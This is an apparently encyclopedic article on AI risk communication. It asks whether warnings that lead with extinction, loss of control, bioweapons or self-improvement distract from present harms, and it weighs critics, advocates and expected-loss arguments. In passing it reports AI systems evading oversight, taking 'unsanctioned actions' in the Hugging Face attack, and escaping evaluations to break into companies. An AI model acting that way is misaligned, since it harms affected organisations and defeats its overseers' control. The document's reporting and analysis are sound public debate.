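# Leading with catastrophic threats in AI risk communication: effects on attention and public perception

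## What it means to lead with a catastrophic threat

AI risk communication means telling people outside the field, such as voters, reporters and legislators, about harms that artificial intelligence causes or could cause. Scientists, company executives, campaigners and journalists all do it. They rarely have room for every danger, and several of the best-known warnings since 2023 have put a catastrophe first, such as human extinction, an engineered plague or machines that nobody can stop. Some communicators think this is a mistake. One complaint is that it draws attention away from present harms, meaning those AI already causes, such as biased decisions, scams, deepfakes, lost work and injury to vulnerable users. Another is that it fails to convince, because extinction by machine sounds like a film plot. Both complaints are about how a warning affects the people who hear it, so evidence can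 help assess them even if people disagree about the danger itself.

Leading with a threat means putting it first in a message, so that it frames everything after it. A catastrophic risk is one that could cause mass death or national disruption, though people draw the line in different places. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in which 272 experts ranked the dangers, set the threshold at more than one million deaths or $100 billion in damage, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. By that definition, a purely financial disaster would qualify. Existential risk is the most extreme kind of catastrophic risk, in which humans go extinct or permanently lose control over the future.

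### Four threat models

A threat model is an account of who or what causes a harm, by what route, and how large the harm is. The term comes from computer security, and AI researchers still use it in roughly the same sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review that the UK government commissioned, includes "threat modeling to identify vulnerabilities" among good risk practices, according to IISD, a policy institute. The term is useful for describing public warnings because it separates the route from the outcome, and two people who both predict disaster can expect it to happen in quite different ways.

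Four threat models dominate public warnings, and two of them start with the AI system itself. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems. Each generation speeds up work on the next, and capability grows faster than people's ability to understand or control it. In loss of control, a system that can evade oversight and carry out long-term plans acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop. Inside Privacy highlights both of these abilities in its summary of the same international report.

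The other two are forms of misuse, in which people use AI to do harm. In a cyberattack, AI finds software flaws, writes phishing messages and runs malware, so attackers need less skill to do serious damage. In a biological attack, AI helps a non-expert make a known agent or an expert design a new one, and the disease spreads before anyone can contain it.

These categories overlap. Recursive self-improvement could bring the other three sooner but doesn't injure anyone by itself, so a communicator who leads with it also has to explain how it would lead to harm. The July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face was a cyberattack and arguably also a loss of control. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, counts it among the "unsanctioned actions" of models under test.

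### What four warnings put first

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and the rest places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI developers. The statement calls for priority without addressing anyone in particular or proposing a law, a test or a body to do the work. It also doesn't explain how AI would cause extinction.

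The organisers deliberately kept the statement brief, and the sentence that news outlets reprinted leaves out context given elsewhere. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they acknowledged a wide range of urgent AI risks and explained that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe ones. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reports an email in which Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, listed several ways AI could cause extinction, including bioweapons. The press release also includes a line calling it crucial to address harms that people around the world already feel.

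Coverage of the 4 June 2026 letter on synthetic DNA leads with catastrophe much more than the letter does. In the headline of *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the chief executives warn Congress that AI makes bioweapons "too easy" to design and create. A month later, Axios described the same letter as a warning about "AI-derived bioweapons". The signatories' wording is a good deal milder in the letter itself, which the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) published as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

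Sam Altman of OpenAI and the chief executives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, as did biologists, former security officials and executives of firms that manufacture synthetic DNA. FAI and another think tank, the Institute for Progress, organised it (Quartz, 2026). The signatories asked Congress to require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA, and of the machines that make them, to screen each order for dangerous sequences, verify the customer and keep records. They did not ask for limits on AI models, which several of their companies sell. AI first appears as a source of danger in the third paragraph, where the signatories called the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed" but warned that a lack of expertise, which has so far held back would-be attackers, could become less of a barrier. They added that "Support for screening does not depend on any particular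 view of AI", which may be why both Altman and Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, could sign.

The Axios article is a better example of a message that leads with bioweapons. It opens with a "killer pathogen" as AI leaders' greatest private fear, then describes how someone could use a model to find genetic changes that make a known pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment, make the candidates with cheap gene-editing tools, and release one that disease surveillance misses. It also tells readers that the scenario isn't likely. Most people who heard about the June letter presumably heard something closer to this than to a request about record-keeping, so any effect on public opinion comes largely from the coverage.

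The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July 2026. Its first signers were 1,134 employees of AI companies, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter leads with the threat of recursive self-improvement. The signers wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and they saw a real risk that progress "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

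The letter mentions neither extinction nor present harms. Fortune (2026) found its language "notably careful and slightly vague". Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the letter, thinks the vagueness was needed to get the signatures, since it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of how bad things might get. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned of AI extinction for years, called it "softpedaling" in a reply that Mowshowitz quotes. Soares suspected that the public took "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of a test environment, while the signers meant machines that replace humanity. One signer's account gives his suspicion some support. In September Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, that many of their staff "desperately want to slow down",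 and that this was the letter's intent. Other signers may have meant less by it.

Jacob Coxon warned of both a catastrophic outcome, which the July letter had left out, and the way AI could cause it, which the 2023 statement had left out. On 8 September 2026 Coxon, who was 27 and had spent three years on training research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Zeteo reports that he told CNN he is scared of AI being used to "make itself more intelligent", not of what today's models can do. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at above 10 percent.

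Coxon's post was open to anyone and had passed 150 million views two days later, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026), but he appealed directly to researchers in the labs, urging them to "call for different conditions". Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* quotes him as saying that preventing a global race could require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", but he proposed no bill and named no one who should write one. Forlini adds that he provided no documents, described no specific episode of negligence, and gave ordinary readers nothing to do. He may have had little to disclose. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had been at Anthropic for four months and had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors. He worried about what the race would do to the company later. In the passages of his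 thread that reporters quoted, he does not mention present harms.

None of the four warnings leads with cyberattacks. Hacking appears as supporting evidence. For example, Coxon calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and Marks cites AIs that escaped evaluations and broke into real companies.

### Attention and belief

A warning like Coxon's could have two separate effects. The first is on attention to other concerns. According to the distraction hypothesis, talk of catastrophic AI risk reduces attention to present harms. This hypothesis often rests on the finite pool of worry, the more general idea that people can worry only so much, so a new worry pushes out an old one. The second effect is on how people perceive the threat itself, such as whether it comes to feel real, remote or frightening. Either effect can occur without the other. Someone might find Coxon entirely convincing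 and still worry about deepfakes as much as before. Someone else might dismiss him as a crank, yet miss a story about chatbots and teenagers because their newspaper's editor dropped it to make room for him.

It also matters whose attention is shifting. Researchers can measure individuals' attention through surveys and experiments, the press's through counts of coverage, and institutions' through bills, hearings and budgets. Front pages have a fixed amount of space and legislatures have a fixed calendar, but it is an open question whether people have a fixed capacity for worry. A finding about one kind of attention therefore doesn't establish that the same is true of another, and policy can change without a shift in public attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that when few people rank an issue highly, elites and institutions mostly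 determine what happens to it.

That ranking is salience: how high an issue stands among the problems people or institutions think about unprompted. It is easy to confuse with concern. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025 and found that AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet in the polls they cite, around 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Evidently a person can say yes to a pollster and not think about the subject again for months. (The survey predates Coxon's post by more than a year, so the ranking may have changed.)

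Psychological distance is how far off a risk feels in time, place, likelihood and relevance to oneself. Coxon's "by the end of the decade" shortens the distance in time, whereas the 2023 statement gives no date. "Us all" includes the reader but gives them nothing to picture, and a danger expected soon can still feel remote.

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change attitudes or behaviour by describing a threat. All four warnings fit this definition to some degree, though the June letter fits it least. Efficacy is the belief that a response to the threat exists, that it works and that someone can carry it out. The June letter supports this belief most strongly of the four, because its signatories named one measure, called it well understood, and noted that many DNA suppliers already take it voluntarily. Coxon's post does little to create this belief in anyone outside a laboratory. After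 it spread, a friend of Forlini, a local arts reporter, asked her what to do about the "impending AI apocalypse", and Forlini could find no answer in what he had written.

### What to put first

Communicators and their critics take four positions on what to lead with. Critics of existential warnings, including several whom Prospect quotes, regard them as a distraction and would lead with present harms. Jack Stilgoe of University College London, for example, thinks such warnings take attention away from "where the real power lies". Soares and others who think extinction is a real possibility would lead with the worst outcome in the plainest words, because a softened warning hides how bad they believe the situation is. Trippenbach and colleagues share the worry about extinction but would start with everyday harms, above all to jobs and children, because they think people mobilise around things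 they can relate to their own lives. The fourth position is to lead with what AI systems and the people misusing them have demonstrably done. Forlini comes close to this position when she asks Coxon for "receipts" and for examples specific enough for a regulator to act on.

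## The case that catastrophic warnings displace present harms

The argument for leading with present harms developed in 2023, mostly in replies to open letters. On 28 March that year, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published a letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper critical of large language models, which displeased the researchers who wrote it. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have" in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

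Three days after the letter, the researchers who wrote the paper objected in a joint statement published by the DAIR Institute (2023), an AI ethics research group. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks that help people tell synthetic media from real, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" had overshadowed them. They wrote that the letter ignored harms already under way, including companies exploiting workers and taking data to build their products. They also argued that describing AI as a powerful mind invites readers to hold the machine responsible, when responsibility belongs with the people who built it. They wanted rules requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for what their products put out.

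By July the journal *Nature* had taken the critics' side. Its editors told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price and Connelly (2023) dispute that line in *Nature and the Machines*. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find two complaints in the editorial. One is that doom talk feeds a race among nations to build AI, which attracts investment and weakens calls for regulation. The other is that a narrow group of executives and technologists comes to dominate the discussion. Warnings of extinction could speed up a race rather than slow it because governments may not want their rivals to be the first to own a machine that could end the world.

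Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, a linguist who also co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", were more specific about what regulators miss. Their Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, begins with wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care. They argue that company laboratories publish reports that outsiders cannot check, people worried about doom cite those reports, and regulators end up looking at imaginary scenarios instead of these harms. As an example, they cite the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023. They call the commitments toothless and complain that the companies hinted at apocalyptic threats "instead of emphasizing real ones".

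BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) argues that misinformation and privacy hazards look "trifling" next to human annihilation. This contrast effect differs from the finite pool of worry, because someone may have plenty of worry left but no longer think biased algorithms deserve it.

### The argument after Coxon

When Coxon's resignation revived this debate, Philip Ball objected in Prospect less to the subject of the warning than to how readily reporters treated AI researchers as authorities on it. He describes an edition of the BBC's *Newsnight* in which Hinton called a chance of extinction above 10 percent "not unreasonable" and the presenter replied only, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball argues that the AI industry has set the terms of debate for years, and he quotes Bender's complaint that critical voices end up in the "sceptics box". Hinton is an awkward example of industry influence, since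 he left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Still, the general worry is reasonable, because a newspaper could give extinction and deepfakes equal space and still let people from AI companies decide which is serious.

Other critics want attention returned to what the companies do. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* borrows the writer Dan Davies's term "accountability sink", meaning something that absorbs blame before it can reach a person. It argues that talking about what a superintelligent machine might decide draws attention away from what its makers are choosing now. Its example is the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI called a "warning shot". The Contrarian's columnist wanted to know why the security had been so lax. A columnist in ITWeb, a South African technology publication, similarly argues that when AI agents behave unexpectedly, the incidents call for an investigation of excessive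 permissions, exposed credentials and inadequate supervision, and that saying a system has "gone rogue" shifts the focus from human failures to the machine.

The point about language has some academic support. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of research on why people attribute human qualities to AI, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) suggest that making a machine the subject of an active verb can encourage readers to see intention in the machine. They do not call grammar a cause, and it would take further evidence to show that people who see intention in a machine hold its maker less responsible.

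The complaint about agency also fits warnings of self-improvement and loss of control better than warnings of misuse, where a person is to blame. But that person is the user, so a company could still escape scrutiny by blaming a terrorist who used its system.

Critics can make the distraction argument without thinking badly of the person giving the warning. Marcus (2026) argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that constant talk of the end of the world "has made the situation worse". But he defends Coxon against personal attacks and values Coxon's thread as evidence of what people inside the companies believe.

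### Four separate claims

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument in two steps. Talk of existential risk has certain effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy discussions while they push for self-regulation, lets companies frame the debate around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. If it has those effects, it distracts from present harms. This is a fair summary of what critics say about companies and politicians, but it leaves out what readers feel and what newspapers print. (One of the authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, whose letter the critics were answering.)

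It seems more useful to divide the argument by whose attention or money is affected. Critics are then making four claims, any of which could be true without the others. They say that catastrophic warnings make people worry less about present harms, lead the press to cover those harms less, lead institutions to devote less money, expertise and legal effort to them, and serve the interests of AI companies.

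The claim about worry is the easiest to test. Researchers can show some people a warning like Coxon's, show others something unrelated, and ask both groups how concerned they are about bias and scams. If the critics are right, the first group will be less concerned. Hoes and Gilardi have run experiments of this kind and found no such drop. If people were instead asked to rank the dangers, a lower rank for bias would be weak evidence of displacement, because one danger can move up a ranking only if another moves down. Separate ratings don't have this problem, since they can all rise together. A single headline is also much less exposure than months of coverage, so finding no drop in an experiment doesn't entirely rule out a slow effect.

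For the press, the evidence would be counts of stories, because present harms can get a smaller share of coverage even as the number of stories about them rises. Imagine a newspaper that runs ten AI stories a week, eight of them about present harms. After a dramatic resignation it runs thirty in a week, twelve of them about present harms. Their share has halved, from 80 to 40 percent, but readers get four more of them. To establish displacement, critics would need to show that the number fell, or at least that it fell below what the paper would otherwise have run. It would also help to know whom reporters quote, since that was Ball's complaint.

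Critics have so far relied mostly on expert impressions. University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* reports academic ethicists' view that technology leaders and the reporters who invite their predictions draw attention away from present risks. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, interviewed 25 scholars in summer 2020 and concluded that the dominant stories about AI distract and mislead the public. They state that they studied experts' beliefs about these stories and did not analyse the stories themselves. Their interviews also predate ChatGPT and every warning described here.

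Catastrophic warnings may also displace stories that aren't about AI. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, argues that the press obsession with doomsday hides the collapse of the regulators who are supposed to protect the public. If he is right, a count of AI stories would miss this loss.

The claim about institutions requires evidence that work on catastrophic risk replaced work on present harms. For example, a regulator might move staff from discrimination cases to testing models for bioweapons knowledge, or legislators might drop a clause on hiring software to make room for one on loss of control. New spending on catastrophic risk proves little by itself, because the money might otherwise have gone to something unrelated to AI. Evidence against the claim would be budgets and laws that grew for both kinds of harm, or attention to catastrophe that led to rules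 on other harms. The Contrarian's columnist concedes something similar, describing the latest wave of alarm as "good news" in one respect because more lawmakers began to talk seriously about regulation, and states and cities took up the issue.

The last claim, that warnings serve companies' interests, differs from the others because it could be true even if the warnings made nobody worry less about present harms. Critics could support it by showing that customers or investors respond favorably to frightening claims, or that officials give companies more say over the rules after hearing them. Evidence that the warnings led to lost sales, or to rules the companies had opposed, would count against it.

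### The complements reply

The usual reply to the displacement argument is that one worry about AI tends to increase others. Many people generally mistrust AI and the companies that sell it, and a warning about any one danger can add to that mistrust. Someone who learns that developers can't reliably control their own models has a new reason to doubt the software that screens job applications.

The second part of the reply is that work on current problems could also help prevent extinction threats, as Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* in August 2023. The critics' own proposals give this some support. ITWeb's columnist asks for independent testing, incident reporting and consequences for preventable failures. A duty to report incidents would cover both a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm and an agent that escapes its test environment. Liability gives companies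 a reason to prevent both discrimination and cyberattacks, though it works less well as the harm grows, because no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

One prominent critic, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, has said publicly that he was wrong to think catastrophic warnings distract from present harms. In 2023 he had objected that the hype in the pause letter "makes it harder to tackle real, occurring AI harms" (quoted in Techdirt's *It’s Good That AI Tech Bros Are Thinking*). He applies his revised view to policy as well as individual opinion because, in his view, the AI safety and AI ethics camps have benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's 2023 executive order, even though they are generally unwilling to work together.

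The reply is strongest against the claim about worry, since general mistrust would be expected to make concerns rise together. It answers perhaps half of the claim about institutions. A law on incident reporting can serve both camps with no extra resources, but an expert who spends the year testing models for dangerous biology can't spend it auditing mortgage software. Some remedies also help with only one kind of harm. A federal law requiring DNA sellers to screen their orders, for example, would not help a tenant whom an algorithm had turned down.

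This argument applies less well to press coverage. Mistrust might persuade an editor to hire a second AI reporter, but the front page has the same limited space each day. The argument barely applies to the company-interest claim, because people can grow warier of every AI product while their government still turns to the companies that make them for advice.

### Who gains from a warning

Critics of AI companies argue that catastrophic warnings help sell the companies' products. If a product could wipe out humanity, the reasoning goes, it must be extraordinarily powerful, and so worth a great deal of money. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), calls this "criti-hype", a term Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Serazio (2026) makes much the same case in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy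 sales pitch*.

Seymour thinks Coxon and Hubinger probably believe what they say. A law professor writing in Undark says the same of most people who signed the 2023 extinction statement, but suspects that other motives also played a part. I think this is the right way to state the argument, because a warning can be true even if it serves the interests of the person giving it.

Some critics have proposed a test of whether industry leaders believe their own warnings. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that leaders who truly expected current AI systems or their immediate successors to kill everyone should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. Seymour describes how the companies get around this by arguing that careless people will build the technology if careful people don't. That position is coherent, but also very convenient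 for anyone who wants to keep building. Either way, the test concerns what executives believe, and the danger could exist even if they are insincere about it.

Many people who give these warnings have no AI products to sell. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 10 percent or higher. He adds that the leaders of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies. "Stochastic Parrots" had partly anticipated the point about academics' independence by describing those in the field as "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley". Even so, it is hard to explain such a widespread belief by the sales strategy of a few firms.

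*AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a hostile opinion piece in The Dossier, reports that some of the people most worried about extinction signed a statement in November 2026 accusing Anthropic of exploiting its reputation for safety to advance its commercial and political ambitions. The signatories included Soares, Hendrycks and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who evidently see no conflict between that accusation and their own warnings.

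There is little evidence on whether alarm works as advertising. Two days after Coxon's post, Peck (2026) reported in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* that talk of apocalypse had not put investors off. Wilcox (2026), who makes the company-interest argument from the political right in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, reports that Anthropic later went public at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion. But investors may have ignored the warnings and looked at revenue. Swoboda and colleagues raise a similar problem with the earlier boom, in which funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. ChatGPT could explain both the funding and the alarm.

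Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) makes a complaint that is easier to check. OpenAI included a frightening story about GPT-4 in the model's system card, a document on its training and failures, but left out the human prompts and interventions that had helped produce the behaviour. Whatever the motive, the omission made GPT-4 look more capable than it was. Such stories probably work better as advertising when they are about self-improvement or loss of control than when they are about bioweapons, since few customers would pay more for a model because it might help a terrorist.

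The claim that warnings make companies the natural advisers on regulation looks stronger. In 2023 Altman suggested that the US government license those it trusts to train AI models. The Conversation's *No, AI probably won’t kill us all* quotes Emad Mostaque, who ran the rival firm Stability AI, as saying that licences "are a kinda moat", meaning that they would protect the market leaders from competitors. The June 2026 letter on synthetic DNA also fits the pattern, because AI executives warned of a danger and asked Congress to put the new duties on another industry. But Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and civil society groups also signed the extinction statement, so executives were not the only voices in the debate.

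A company's interests can also favour the critics' position. Nick Clegg, when he was president of global affairs at Meta, argued that current problems with AI deserve full attention and was sceptical of speculative predictions about its future. Meta also develops AI and would have had reason to dislike strict rules for the most powerful models. If a speaker's interests were enough to discredit a message, they would also discredit Clegg's advice to concentrate on present harms.

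## The case for leading with the worst outcomes

People who favor starting with extinction, loss of control or AI self-improvement argue that the attention a risk gets should depend on the size of the possible loss as well as its likelihood. They add that speakers who expect the worst mislead people by opening with something milder, and that audiences won't ask for strong measures if they are warned about a small problem.

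### Big bang, low bar

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) makes the argument about the size of the possible harm, building on the reply to *Nature* that he co-wrote in 2023. He starts from the safety rule that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He proposes the title as a slogan for the rule because he thinks even experts forget it in public debate, and he wants it to be as easy to remember as "correlation is not causation".

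Price then asks which mistake would be worse, an approach he borrows from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat many people for heart attacks they aren't having, because missing a real one is so much worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. In both cases, the burden of proof falls on whoever risks the worse mistake. For extinction, the worse mistake is to dismiss a real danger, so he puts the burden of proof on those who want to set the risk aside.

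New dangers have no accident record to learn from. Price advises listening to the experts and not holding an unwelcome message against them. He gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the booster rockets, warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. NASA's managers said they had aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, but when the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed NASA engineers, they estimated about 1 in 100.

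Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the whole species. The comparison is loose because it isn't clear what would count as one "flight" in AI development, but the estimates people quote are so far above the limit that this hardly matters. Hinton's estimate is 10 to 20 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

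Price objects that *Nature*'s editors dismissed scientists such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley as fearmongers, though the editors lacked comparable expertise, let alone enough to be as certain as the stakes require. He calls this "little short of reckless". His objection doesn't depend on AI actually being this dangerous, and he says he isn't taking a side on that. He accepts that major figures are on both sides, but he thinks even an expert who dismisses the danger should first ask how likely they are to be wrong.

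Price wants researchers and regulators to work on short-term and long-term risks together, and he thinks it would be a mistake to neglect either. That is a good reason to include extinction in a message, but putting it in the opening sentence needs a further argument.

### A worked example

One way to compare a small, likely harm with a huge, unlikely one is by expected loss, which is the chance of each harm multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Imagine, using invented figures, a country that faces two dangers over the next ten years. Faulty hospital software will almost certainly kill 1,000 people. An engineered pandemic probably won't happen, but it would kill 10 million. Two experts disagree about how likely the pandemic is.

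| Danger | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital software | 95% | 1,000 | 950 |
| Pandemic, according to the worried expert | 1 in 100 | 10 million | 100,000 |
| Pandemic, according to the sceptic | 1 in 1 million | 10 million | 10 |

If the worried expert is right, the pandemic deserves more attention even if attention does little to prevent it. Suppose a campaign about the software could halve the deaths it causes, saving about 475 people. The same effort spent on the pandemic might only reduce its probability from 1 percent to 0.99 percent, but that would save 1,000 people in expectation. If the sceptic is right, the pandemic effort would save only a tenth of a person in expectation, and the campaign should be about hospitals.

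If the country can't tell which expert to believe and gives each equal weight, the chance of a pandemic is about half a percent and the expected deaths are about 50,000. The pandemic's expected deaths exceed the hospital software's unless people are more than 99 percent sure that the sceptic is right. This illustrates Price's burden of proof, because a very low estimate is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it, and even a small chance that the reasoning is wrong can matter more than the estimate. If the pandemic would kill all eight billion people on Earth, a chance of only about 1 in 8 million would be enough to match the hospital software's expected deaths.

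### When the probability is a guess

The same arithmetic can make almost any feared outcome a priority, as long as it is big enough and listeners grant it a small probability. In the example, 1 percent is ten thousand times the sceptic's estimate, and accepting it settles the question, even though "Surely you'd give it at least 1 percent" sounds like a modest request. A prediction that depends on several doubtful steps could deserve far less than 1 percent, and people's reluctance to sound overconfident isn't evidence for a higher probability.

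Price discusses a version of this objection called Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of a large enough loss seems to justify almost any demand. He grants that the worry is reasonable in general but replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are "very far from tiny". He also accepts that these probabilities are imprecise and contested, but argues that decision-makers often have nothing better than experts' rough judgments and that doing nothing is also a choice.

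This is a fair reply to the mugging problem, but the case then depends heavily on what the experts' numbers mean. According to Axios, people inside an AI lab can use a 10 percent chance of doom as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside hear it more as they would hear Boeing's head of safety say, just before takeoff, that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. A communicator who quotes 10 percent as though it came from crash records claims to know more than the experts do. It would be more accurate to say that many people who build AI think it could kill everyone, and that nobody knows how to measure the odds.

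A critic writing in the magazine Persuasion points out that holding AI back might also lead to deaths, because AI that could help design a deadly virus could also help develop a vaccine against it. A full calculation would have to include those deaths. Those who want to stop AI development can reply that a delay is easier to recover from than extinction. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt, says it would be tragic never to build smarter-than-human systems and hopes people will build them once they know how to do so safely.

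### Saying what you believe

In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI explained why its staff had chosen to be candid despite advice to be more diplomatic. They thought plenty of other organisations were already offering "the watered-down version of the message" in public while agreeing with MIRI in private. They also thought that audiences can tell when they are being manipulated, and that no milder message would persuade governments to take a step as drastic as shutting down frontier AI development. They accepted that some people might discount them or stop inviting them in the short term.

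Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives a more practical reason. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, he says that people who argue for issues they privately consider secondary tend to sound slightly off, so listeners conclude that they are confused or hiding something. He also doubts that there is time to spend many years working up from familiar problems to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. MIRI's staff see a similar problem with waiting for a convincing demonstration, because they think the abilities that worry them most can't really be shown until it is too late.

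In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern any of them raised was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official was much more worried about self-improving AI wiping out humanity, and replied that this could start in as little as three years.

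Soares also cites the praise his book received before publication. He thinks he and his co-author approached seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified endorsement. He acknowledges that most elected officials declined to comment, and that the members of Congress who praised the book privately would not do so in public. The evidence also lacks a comparison, because nobody gave the same readers a milder book.

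The argument from candour is more convincing as a moral argument than as a theory of persuasion, but it applies only to people who expect the worst. Someone who thinks terrorists with AI are a bigger danger than AI acting on its own would mislead people by opening with AI acting on its own. Candour also depends more on what speakers leave out than on the order in which they say things. A speaker who starts with a hacking incident and gets to extinction a minute later hasn't hidden anything. Soares is really criticising people who never mention extinction.

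The experience of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, suggests that a blunt claim still needs authoritative backing. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez advises campaigners not to open with a bare "AI poses an extinction risk". The listener is likely to ask "How so?", and she doesn't think a campaigner has the authority to answer convincingly. She still starts with extinction, but does so by showing lawmakers the 2023 extinction statement and its signatories, who include Nobel laureates and the people who run AI companies.

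About one in three of the UK lawmakers she and her colleagues met agreed to support ControlAI's campaign publicly. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza, reports that the campaign had 125 supporters in the UK's parliaments by May 2026, and that nearly half of the politicians who had not already backed it did so after a meeting. The assessment comes from members of a group that works with ControlAI. Lawmakers signed ControlAI's statement even though people had told the organization at the outset that none would accept such strong wording. ControlAI didn't test a milder statement, so it is hard to say whether one would have won more support. Politicians who agree to a meeting about AI risk may also be more sympathetic than the rest.

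### Does the remedy follow the threat?

The third argument bears most directly on what a message should lead with. If people ask for solutions to the problem they have heard about, warnings about job losses or deepfakes will lead to policies on jobs or laws on deepfakes. Soares acknowledges that these problems partly overlap with superintelligence, but he doesn't expect a society to stop a race that it doesn't know is happening.

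ControlAI has organised its work around this idea. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour argue in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that a vague dislike of AI leads to weak, unfocused policy, because a ban would be costly and politicians will always be under pressure to settle for half-measures. ControlAI once campaigned against deepfakes, but since the end of 2024 it has worked only on extinction risk, and it now counts staff time spent promoting topics such as job loss or AI ethics as a failure. It also declines to support a moratorium on AI data centres because it thinks this would not deal with the extinction risk.

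*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) provides the best example of a remedy that fits the wrong threat. In April 2026, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from wide release because of what it could do in a cyberattack. According to Miotti, the US government responded with voluntary reviews of models before release, and later with export controls on who could use them. Those measures make sense against a hacker with access to a powerful tool, but they do much less to prevent a developer from losing control of its own system, which could happen before any release.

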